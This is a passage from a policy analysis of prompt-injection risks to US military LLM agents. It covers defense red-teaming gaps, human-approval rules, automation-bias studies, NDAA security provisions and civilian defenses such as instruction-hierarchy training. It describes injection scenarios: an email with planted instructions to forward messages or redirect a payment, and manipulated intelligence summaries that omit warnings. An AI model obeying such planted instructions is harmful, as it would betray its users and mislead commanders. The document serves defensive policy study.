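There is good evidence that the department keeps test results secret. DOT&E said publicly that a new Navy refueling ship was effective and suitable, but put its full evaluation in a classified report. It also lists as complete a submission that Senate appropriators requested on the Joint Fires Network, the system related to Maven, but the list doesn't describe the submission's contents. The public learned of Chiulli's memo only through a leak. Army Cyber Command has also released no results from testing its agents.

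Secrecy would be reasonable in many of these cases, because a detailed report of successful attacks could help an adversary repeat them. Withholding every summary figure is harder to justify. The Gray Swan competition's organizers published success rates for named models, and NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, argues that results from such competitions help improve later tests. However, the success rate of attacks on a military system would be more sensitive than that of attacks on a commercial one, because an enemy could use it to choose which system to attack first.

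But officials themselves described the testing as missing, which secrecy doesn't explain. In March 2025 Bastian told potential contractors that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". He added that the department had no test range for such work, no adequate tools, and no organization with proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. His military post gave him access to more than the public record, and he was describing the department's abilities, not its publications. The department's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), likewise describes the methods for testing AI-enabled systems as "still emerging".

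The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reaches a similar conclusion from outside government. This policy memo describes the Defense Department's AI evaluations as ad hoc or led by vendors. Its main example is a pilot with Scale AI, begun in February 2024, to develop tests for defense uses. The memo calls for the department to do its own red-teaming before it deploys a model, using classified knowledge of threats that outside companies would lack.

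These sources have reasons to emphasize the gap. Bastian was presenting a program meant to fill it, DOT&E was asking for resources, and the policy memo argued for a larger budget. Bastian was also thinking mainly of vehicles and other battlefield machines, and he spoke a year before GenAI.mil gained agents. The department may have built a capable team for testing LLM agents since then.

If the Defense Department had systematically red-teamed LLM agents by early 2025, there might be some public sign of it. SABER works at the Secret level, yet DARPA published its purpose, schedule, scoring formula and limits, and its contract awards are public. The searches found no comparable documents for a program to red-team LLM agents, although they were not exhaustive and a more highly classified program might leave none. The evidence therefore suggests that the department had done little systematic testing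 of this kind by then, and that it would probably keep the results of any later testing secret.

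## Does keeping a human in charge protect against manipulated advice?

Most military policies on AI keep a person responsible for the use of force. If people follow these policies, a manipulated agent cannot order a strike by itself. The protection is much weaker when the agent only gives advice, because the responsible person may not notice that the advice is wrong and may approve what the adversary wanted. In experiments, people often fail to notice wrong advice.

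### What the rules cover

The main public rules are a US directive on autonomous weapons, the Defense Department's AI principles, a political declaration the United States launched in 2023, British and NATO policies, a Chinese position paper, and several statements on nuclear weapons. Only some of them apply to decision support.

| Policy | What it asks for | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
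| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Human judgment over the use of force | Only as part of a weapon system |
| US Defense Department AI principles (2020) | Judgment, care and continued responsibility | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Responsible use, with training against overreliance | Yes, explicitly |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Human oversight | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | Clear human responsibility | Yes, in general terms |
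| Chinese position paper (2021) | Human control of weapons | Mainly weapons |
| US Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | A person involved in informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Yes, for nuclear use |
| US–China talks (November 2026) | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Apparently, but no agreed text is public |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this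 in urgent cases. The directive therefore permits some weapons that choose their own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive does not require a "human in the loop".

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. The cyberspace exclusion appears to cover Project Griffin and ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned agents for defending and attacking networks. It is less clear whether the directive covers Maven. A semi-autonomous weapon system can include software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks those already selected, and Maven does similar work, but public accounts do not show that the department treats it as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading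 to a strike should count as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. Even if Maven did count, it would not need the senior review as long as it left the choice of target to an operator.

The directive requires AI inside a weapon to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and its definition of failure includes decoys and enemy cyberattacks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it, which is too strong for AI inside a weapon. If an LLM controlling part of a weapon followed a planted instruction, that would count as a failure under the directive, but misinforming the commander from outside the weapon probably would not.

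### Revisions in 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required a yearly review. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted his point that existing procedures ensure that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said the update was still pending. The 2023 text is the latest public version that searches found, though the department may have completed a new one without publishing it.

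A reported change to targeting doctrine could affect decision support more directly. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on SoftwareSeni's business blog, Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the department had approved the new doctrine in April without disclosing it. As the blog describes it, a commander supervises AI-generated recommendations and can veto them, instead of approving each engagement in advance. The department has not released the text, and a secondhand account is weak evidence of what it contains. If this description is right, a manipulated recommendation could go ahead because nobody objected in time.

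Congress has considered rules that go further than the directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and let people intervene. The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses. These records could help investigators find a planted instruction after a bad recommendation, but most would not warn the person approving the recommendation. The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a section on updating policy for "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems." Congress could still change both drafts.

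### Policies that reach beyond weapons

The Defense Department's 2020 AI principles apply to all its AI, whether used for an intelligence summary or a missile. They call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care," remain responsible for how they use the technology, and have a suitable understanding of its methods and data sources. The principles do not specify how much checking is enough. An official quoted by NOTUS described current practice similarly, saying that a human is always in the loop and the operator is responsible.

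The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more specific. It is not legally binding, but more than 50 countries have endorsed it. Its definition of military AI includes decision support systems, and it calls for training so that people who use or approve these systems can reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Of the policies in the table, it comes closest to addressing manipulated advice, although its remedy for overreliance is to train the user.

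British policy also extends beyond weapons. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, governs AI across the ministry's work. It uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts with the American "human judgment". NATO's 2021 principles also apply to AI in general, and call for clear human responsibility, AI that people can understand and trace, and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. But people may see no reason to switch off an agent that produces a plausible but slanted summary.

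China's 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, focuses on weapon systems. It calls for people to keep control of them and to be able to suspend them at any time. In earlier talks, China had proposed a much narrower definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons, limited largely to lethal machines that nobody can stop after launch. Neither text contains a detailed rule for software that advises a commander.

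### Nuclear decisions and the talks with China

American nuclear policy has gone further than the rules for other weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

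It is unclear how much of the wider American promise still applies. Biden's 2024 guidance on AI in national security prohibited agencies from removing a human from actions critical to informing or executing nuclear decisions. That guidance accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which the White House rescinded in June 2026 along with "associated guidance". The replacement's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association. An agent could therefore still influence a launch decision through the choice of targets.

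Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent's wording is broad enough to cover decision support, but an officer who approves a recommendation without reading the evidence would meet that requirement.

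### Who decides and what that person sees

These rules mostly settle who has authority and who is responsible afterward. A prompt injection can leave both unchanged while altering the information the decision depends on. According to the Department of War, Cameron Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" when the department launched Agent Network, its project to give commanders options within seconds. A commander who chooses from those options still exercises judgment, even if an adversary has influenced which ones are on the list.

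Directive 3000.09 has a related problem in how it defines the harm it is meant to prevent. It describes an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If misleading inputs cause a targeting aid to misidentify a target, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, and a commander approves the strike, it is debatable whether the engagement was unintended. The commander meant to hit that place but believed it was something else.

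Approval also applies only to what the agent presents. If an agent omits a warning from its summary, a careful officer could check every item and find no error. The email scenario in the Gray Swan competition involved the same kind of omission.

The usual argument that human control protects against manipulated advice is that commanders have always worked with deceptive intelligence. Prisoners lie, double agents pass on false reports, and enemies build decoys, so armies employ staffs to compare sources and test claims. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, described a 230-page American manual with procedures for identifying and approving targets correctly. The manual warns that failures of diligence can have negative strategic consequences in extreme cases. CSIS reports that analysts are still responsible for checking the labels Maven's AI produces.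 Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war with Iran, though AI changed how that judgment works.

This reply is right that a commander does not need perfect information, and that an agent's report deserves the same suspicion as an informant's. Agents might also give the staff more time to check reports. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If armies used the time they saved to examine doubtful reports, agents could make deception harder.

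But armies can also use the saving to employ fewer people or strike more targets. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller cell has far fewer people who might recognize that a report is wrong. Automating data gathering also removes an informal check, because people who gather data by hand read at least some of it. The old procedures protect against a manipulated agent only if people still carry them out using evidence that the agent has not selected or rewritten.

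### Experiments on wrong machine advice

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a machine did not point out and to follow wrong recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. All the students could see instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right.

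When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the instruments showed it was wrong. The students made these errors because they stopped looking for the correct information, which was on the screen throughout.

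*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same three researchers and Rosenblatt, compared two-person crews with people working alone and found them equally prone to both kinds of error. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Such training may therefore not protect readers of intelligence summaries, where an adversary may only want the agent to leave something out.

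For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants were given a military task in which they tried to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They gave a first answer, and some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final one. This let Horowitz and Kahn measure how often advice changed people's answers and whether the change was for the better.

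In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected the results. The study gives little support to the claim that people always defer to machines, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some users trust it more without improving their judgment. The participants were members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently.

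Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Although they could examine the original images while using the system, the most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

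Doctors using an LLM have shown a similar but smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT. The other could consult ChatGPT advice in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the altered advice.

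That experiment is the closest of these to the case of a manipulated agent, because someone had deliberately altered fluent advice and the users did not know which parts were wrong. The score difference is averaged over all six cases, so it understates the effect on the three with errors. But a diagnosis has a correct answer that doctors can often work out from a short case description, while an analyst judging an enemy's intentions may have conflicting reports and no agreed answer. Analysts do have the advantage of being trained to expect deception.

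### The pace of strikes on Iran

The 2026 war with Iran suggests how much time such checking might get. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Stanley's later total of 13,000 in 38 days averages 342 a day, which is consistent with the first-day figure because a campaign can plausibly start at a faster pace than it maintains. Neither figure is an independent count of strikes.

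One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target. At the average pace of the 38 days, one team would have had about four minutes per target, and ten teams about 42 minutes.

| Pace | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in the first day | 86 seconds per target | 14 minutes per target |
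| 342 targets a day, the 38-day average | 4 minutes per target | 42 minutes per target |

The four-minute and 42-minute averages are illustrations, because public sources do not give the number of teams that worked on the strikes or the time they spent on each target. The calculation also assumes that review happened on the day of the strike. Staffs often study fixed targets such as bases and command posts for months before a war, so many of the first 1,000 may have received far more attention. Mobile targets that appear during the fighting leave less time, so people may have reviewed many of them more quickly than either average suggests.

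Even 14 minutes may not be enough. The doctors who received altered advice from ChatGPT had about 12 and a half minutes per case, and their scores still fell. They worked from a short written description, whereas a targeting team may need to request imagery or find the person who wrote a report. In 86 seconds, someone could confirm that a recommendation looked reasonable but could hardly trace it to its sources.

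Maven can also produce recommendations faster than the United States struck targets. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, though this describes its capacity rather than how the military used it. At that rate, giving each target 14 minutes would require about 240 teams working at once. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. He gave no figure for how long those decisions took or how often people rejected a recommendation.

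CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigor. It gives evidence for the increase in speed but no comparable measurement of errors. To test the claim about rigor, the military would need to compare how often teams catch wrong recommendations at different speeds.

### When approval is a real check

Human approval can catch manipulated advice if the person has enough time, can read the original source, has an independent second source, and is free to refuse. The time allowed should depend on the evidence, because confirming that a known airfield is still in use takes less work than deciding whether an intercepted conversation is genuine. When recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them, a command has to slow the agent down, add reviewers, or accept that some approvals are a formality.

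In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine published an account of the war in Gaza in which human review had become a formality. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military disputed the account, calling the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender was not described as an LLM, but the reviewer's work would be no easier with one.

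Reading the original source is the most direct protection against prompt injection, because the reviewer may find the planted instruction or see that the source doesn't support the agent's conclusion. The agent's own explanation can't replace this check, because the same instruction can influence the explanation. On classified networks, though, a reviewer may not have clearance for the report behind a summary. Checking the cited reports also won't reveal what the agent left out, so somebody has to read a sample of the material it discarded.

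A second source helps against both injection and ordinary deception, but only if it is independent of the first. According to Sandboxx, Maven takes in social media posts as well as drone video and radar. In December 2025 an Army task force for southern Europe and Africa connected it to Dataminr news alerts and to social media platforms, which it used to display public sentiment. A news alert and a sentiment chart can look like separate evidence when both come from the same false posts. Asking another agent to read the same document is no better, since the attacks in the Gray Swan competition often worked on more than one company's model. Satellite imagery of the place named in an intercepted message would be a stronger check, because an adversary would have to falsify two different kinds of intelligence.

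An officer's freedom to reject an agent's advice depends on the consequences of rejecting it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people were less likely to miss problems the automation had not flagged, or to follow its wrong advice, when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things did not have this effect. If superiors count approved targets, officers have a reason to accept the agent's advice. They have more reason to check the underlying file if they must later defend the accuracy of each decision. Officers also need inaction to be the default, so that a recommendation lapses if nobody has had time to examine it.

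Commanders could measure whether reviewers use their freedom to reject an agent's recommendations. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them. A command could do the same in exercises by adding known errors to an agent's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. The public accounts of Maven do not describe such a test.

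## What security do law and procurement rules require?

In December 2025 Congress ordered the US Department of Defense to write a security policy for AI that addresses prompt injection by name. The order is part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Other sections of the act extend security duties to the companies that supply AI and create a team to assess their models. The department also has a general process for approving software and a 2025 guide to applying it to AI.

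| Rule | Whom it binds | Bearing on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The department | Requires a policy that addresses it by name |
| Section 1513 | The department, and through it companies that develop, deploy, store or host its AI | Covers "adversarial tampering" without naming injection |
| Section 1533 | The department | Requires procedures for testing models |
| 2025 guide | Nobody, because it is advisory | Lists "injection attacks" among several threats |
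| Authorization to operate | Every system the department runs | Depends on the evidence the approving official asks for |

### Section 1512

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the department 180 days to develop and implement the policy. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the deadline was 16 June 2026. The policy must address:

- protection against threats specific to AI, including "adversarial prompt injection", jailbreaks, data leaks, tampering with models and attacks through suppliers
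- security measures throughout a system's life
- the adoption of security frameworks that industry recognizes
- standards for governing, testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, so that they withstand "corruption and unauthorized manipulation"
- training that prepares staff to find and reduce weaknesses specific to AI

The section does not define prompt injection, distinguish direct from indirect attacks, or set a maximum attack success rate. The department's policy could therefore comply whether it required every program to pass an injection test or only to consider the threat. The required testing standards may matter more than the list of threats, since "unauthorized manipulation" is broad enough to include an instruction that makes an agent slant a summary. Deceptive content fits the wording less well, because it misleads the system without interfering with how the system works.

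Section 1512 also required a review of the department's AI security and a report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing protections and assess the risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also analyze commercial products that protect AI systems while they run.

In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the department still owed Congress the report. One web search and one news search found no sign that the department had issued the policy or delivered the report. It may still have done both, since the section does not require it to publish either. The section sets no penalty for missing the deadlines.

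The department has published other AI rules in the meantime. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on the day the report was due, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. That guidance covers software that people write with AI's help, not the security of the AI itself. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* on plans relevant to the training element of Section 1512. But the people who read an agent's intelligence summaries are usually not cybersecurity staff. Section 1515 of the act may cover those readers, because it requires the department to include AI in its cybersecurity training for personnel generally.

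The British and NATO documents closest to Section 1512 are JSP 936 and the 2021 principles, policies the ministry and the alliance set for themselves. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### Security duties for contractors

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Department of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend its procurement regulations to require contractors to follow the framework. This requirement applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department.

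The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its strictest requirements should apply to the most capable AI systems and protect them much as national security systems, the government's name for its most sensitive computer systems, are protected.

Much of the section aims to protect the model as a valuable asset. It covers AI systems and their components, such as source code, model weights and training data, and calls for security in proportion to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with them. A prompt injection changes only the model's context and leaves those components unchanged. Whether an injection counts as "tampering" will depend on how the department writes the framework. The monitoring and incident reports would be useful in either case.

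The section sets no date for finishing the framework. It required only a progress update to Congress, also due on 16 June 2026. The department must, under the section, weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of each added security requirement, so companies have a legal basis for arguing that a proposed rule is too burdensome.

Congress wanted the department to build the framework on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect government information on their own networks. In a memo of 13 July, the department suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which was planned for 10 November 2026 and would have made wider use of outside assessors. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* now lets program managers require only self-assessments, and tells them to remove requirements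 for outside or government assessors from current solicitations. The department can still conduct selected assessments itself.

The suspension changed who checks contractors but not their underlying duties. A contracting memo from the Department of War (2026) confirms that they must still meet the baseline standard for protecting sensitive information. Even in full force, CMMC would not have tested how a model responds to planted text, because it concerns contractors' networks. The suspension matters for AI mainly because a company that assesses itself has an interest in the result, and the Section 1513 framework may have the same weakness. The department began a 60-day review of the program but has left open what happens to the suspension afterward.

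### A team to assess models

Section 1533 requires a team led by the CDAO, with members from several parts of the department, to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the team must cover models already in use and write guidelines for those the department may buy later. The framework should include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That overview, from April 2026, does not report whether the department had set up the team.

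Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs that they pursue aims their users did not intend, recommends that the department write acceptable failure rates into the test plan before testing begins. Otherwise, an office could see the result first and then decide that the measured rate is good enough. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from more testing, but its recommendation would also supply the threshold that Section 1512 lacks.

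The team could run the same injection attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and publish a ranking inside the department. The team would learn less about finished agents this way, because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

Congress also tried to protect the people who run these tests. Section 1507 bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless the secretary first gives Congress a certification. The act passed about six months after the cuts at DOT&E, the department's weapons testing office.

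### What an authorization to operate covers

Every system the department runs needs an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the remaining security risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how this works for AI. It divides an AI system into the model and an "infrastructure layer", the computers and software that host the model. The approval then proceeds roughly as follows:

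1. The system's owner decides how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause.
2. The owner selects security controls, such as access limits and audit logs, from a standard catalog and records any departures from it.
3. Specialists scan the infrastructure for known flaws and assess the model separately.
4. The results of both go into one package for the authorizing official.
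5. The official refuses the system or accepts the remaining risk, with a written plan for flaws that nobody has fixed.
6. Staff keep monitoring the system and review its controls every year.

The model therefore receives an assessment, not its own authorization, and that assessment becomes part of the evidence for authorizing the system that hosts it.

The guide lists "injection attacks" and "evasion attacks" among the threats to infrastructure used for developing AI. It does not specify whether "injection" refers to planted instructions or to older attacks such as SQL injection. An evasion attack alters an input so that a model misjudges it. The guide also warns that failing to assess algorithms and training data may expose a model to "adversary injections or backdoors". It relies on ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI maintained by the research organization MITRE, for more detail on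 threats.

Some of the checks address prompt injection better than others. A vulnerability scan looks for known software flaws, so it cannot show how a model will react to an instruction in an intercepted message. Access limits reduce what a manipulated agent can reach, and audit logs help after an attack. The guide also calls for testing in realistic contested conditions, where testers could choose to include planted text.

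But the guide is advisory, and each part of the department chooses which of its controls to use. It did not apply to systems already in operation when it was issued, although it encourages their owners to use it when updating them. It also leaves performance expectations to other documents. Two authorizing officials could therefore follow the guide and approve the same product after asking for very different evidence about prompt injection.

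An authorization can also record serious problems without preventing a system's use. Gabriele Chiulli, who was responsible for authorizing the Army's NGC2 prototype, called it "very high risk", and the Army then had to decide how to respond.

### Approving a platform and approving its agents

GenAI.mil shows the limits of approving systems one at a time. Its users built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. Reviewing each agent for one hour would take one specialist about 50 years of full-time work. The department cannot have put all of them through the full approval process, so their security rests mostly on the approval of the platform.

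This would be a serious gap if each agent could do something new. An agent's builder chooses its instructions and source material, and those choices affect both what an attacker can plant and what a planted instruction can do. The platform's reviewers could not have examined choices users had not yet made. F5's warning about relying on a network's accreditation applies equally to an agent on an approved portal.

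There is a good argument for the department's approach, though. Government systems routinely inherit security controls from the platform they run on, and nobody reviews every spreadsheet that an employee makes with an approved program. If the platform prevents all its agents from sending email, changing records or reaching other networks, one review of those limits covers those harms for 100,000 agents. An official complained in September that GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs, but the lack of one also makes the portal safer.

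The argument covers harmful actions better than bad advice, because limiting an agent's tools does not prevent it from leaving a warning out of a staff estimate. Some of the most popular agents on the portal draft staff estimates. The argument also weakens whenever the department connects the agents to something new, such as an inbox or an operational database. Each new connection would need another review, because the earlier approval assumed that a manipulated agent could not reach that system.

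A sensible division would be to approve simple assistants through the platform and review an agent separately once it can act outside the portal or informs a decision about the use of force. The guide allows this because it calls for officials to consider the actions an AI system performs and recommends that owners reconsider a system's category as its outputs change.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

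Congress has considered adding to these duties. A subcommittee draft from May 2026, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Staff and contractors would have to report these promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether each case needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. In the most serious cases, the department would need a written plan and proof that the fixes were in place before it could keep using the system.

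The draft defines an incident broadly enough to include many successful injections. An incident occurs when an AI system operates outside its approved limits, causes unintended harm or materially degrades a mission, or when it could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not. An exploitable weakness would count even if nobody had yet used it. The draft also protects people from retaliation if they report in good faith, and requires that investigators have access to the logs they need.

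Such a program could begin to fill the gap in public knowledge about attacks on military agents. The department would have to send Congress a yearly unclassified report from 2027 through 2031, with an optional classified annex, on the number of cases and the main trends. The count would still miss any injection that its victims mistook for an ordinary error.

Another section of the draft would establish a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. This section is also numbered 1512, but it has a different purpose from the 2026 provision. To save time, officials would reuse evidence from earlier authorizations. The framework would include adversarial testing, keep a register of versions and their security status, and follow the policies that the 2026 act requires.

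It makes sense to reuse evidence about buildings, networks and access controls, which stay the same when a new model arrives. Each new model needs its own injection tests, however, because resistance varies so much between models. A contest as long as Gray Swan's three-week competition would take most of the 30 days, although automated attacks can run faster. The draft also requires the department to measure how long approvals take, but its section on metrics does not include a measure of how well approved models withstand attack, so officials might find it easier to show that approvals are quick than that the models are secure.

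None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines, and may have changed the subcommittee's text before the vote. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats opposed the bill because of the war with Iran and had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a House-passed text with a Senate committee text, and two later news searches found no compromise between them.

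### Speed and security

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in January 2026 as a memo to senior leaders and commanders, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". DiMolfetta (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI and told the FBI and the office that oversees US intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies. An executive order earlier that month sought faster use of AI in cyber defense and rejected a licensing system for AI development.

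Supporters of faster approval fear that an adversary will gain an advantage while American officials complete paperwork. Faster approval can also improve security. GPT-6 Astra, for example, withstood Gray Swan's repeated attacks much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a department that took a year to approve each model would leave its staff with the more vulnerable one. Slow approval may also encourage people to use unapproved tools, a risk that Congress asked the department to assess in its August report.

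The main argument for caution is that a commander cannot undo a strike based on a manipulated recommendation, while a company can withdraw a faulty product. Newer models are also not better in every respect, and a hurried review is most likely to skip slow tests, such as having people search for new attacks on the complete system.

Congress left the department to settle this conflict case by case. Section 1513 calls for rules proportionate to risk, so the department could approve a new model within 30 days for drafting reports but take longer to approve it for ranking targets or changing a network's defenses. An approval for one use would then have to state plainly that it does not extend to the others.

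## How do civilian defenses against prompt injection work?

Civilian developers protect agents in four main ways. They train the model to rank instructions by source, filter its inputs and outputs, design the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions, and limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns against directly comparing published results for these defenses, because they act at different points in a system.

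An ordinary office task shows the differences. A user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice that has arrived by email, and the agent can read the inbox and make bank payments. An attacker could interfere in three ways:

- by adding an unrelated instruction to the email, such as to forward the user's other messages
- by adding an instruction to pay the invoice into a different account
- by sending a false invoice that contains the attacker's account number and no instruction to the agent

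The false invoice is deceptive content, while the two planted instructions are prompt injections.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the instruction hierarchy a precise form and describe how OpenAI trains a model to follow it. The model considers each source in turn, from the system message down to the results of tool calls. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions the model has considered so far, and let *C*ᵢ be the set that the next source's instructions allow. The rule is then:

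*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, if they do not

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when doing so does not break a higher-ranked one. If the developer has told the agent to do only what the user asks, a model that applies this rule will not forward the messages. The instruction to use a different account is harder to block because it does not contradict a request that says only to pay the invoice. The rule protects the payment only if the developer or user has also specified which accounts are acceptable.

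Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Each exercise worked as follows:

1. The researchers supplied a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that could check whether an answer obeyed it.
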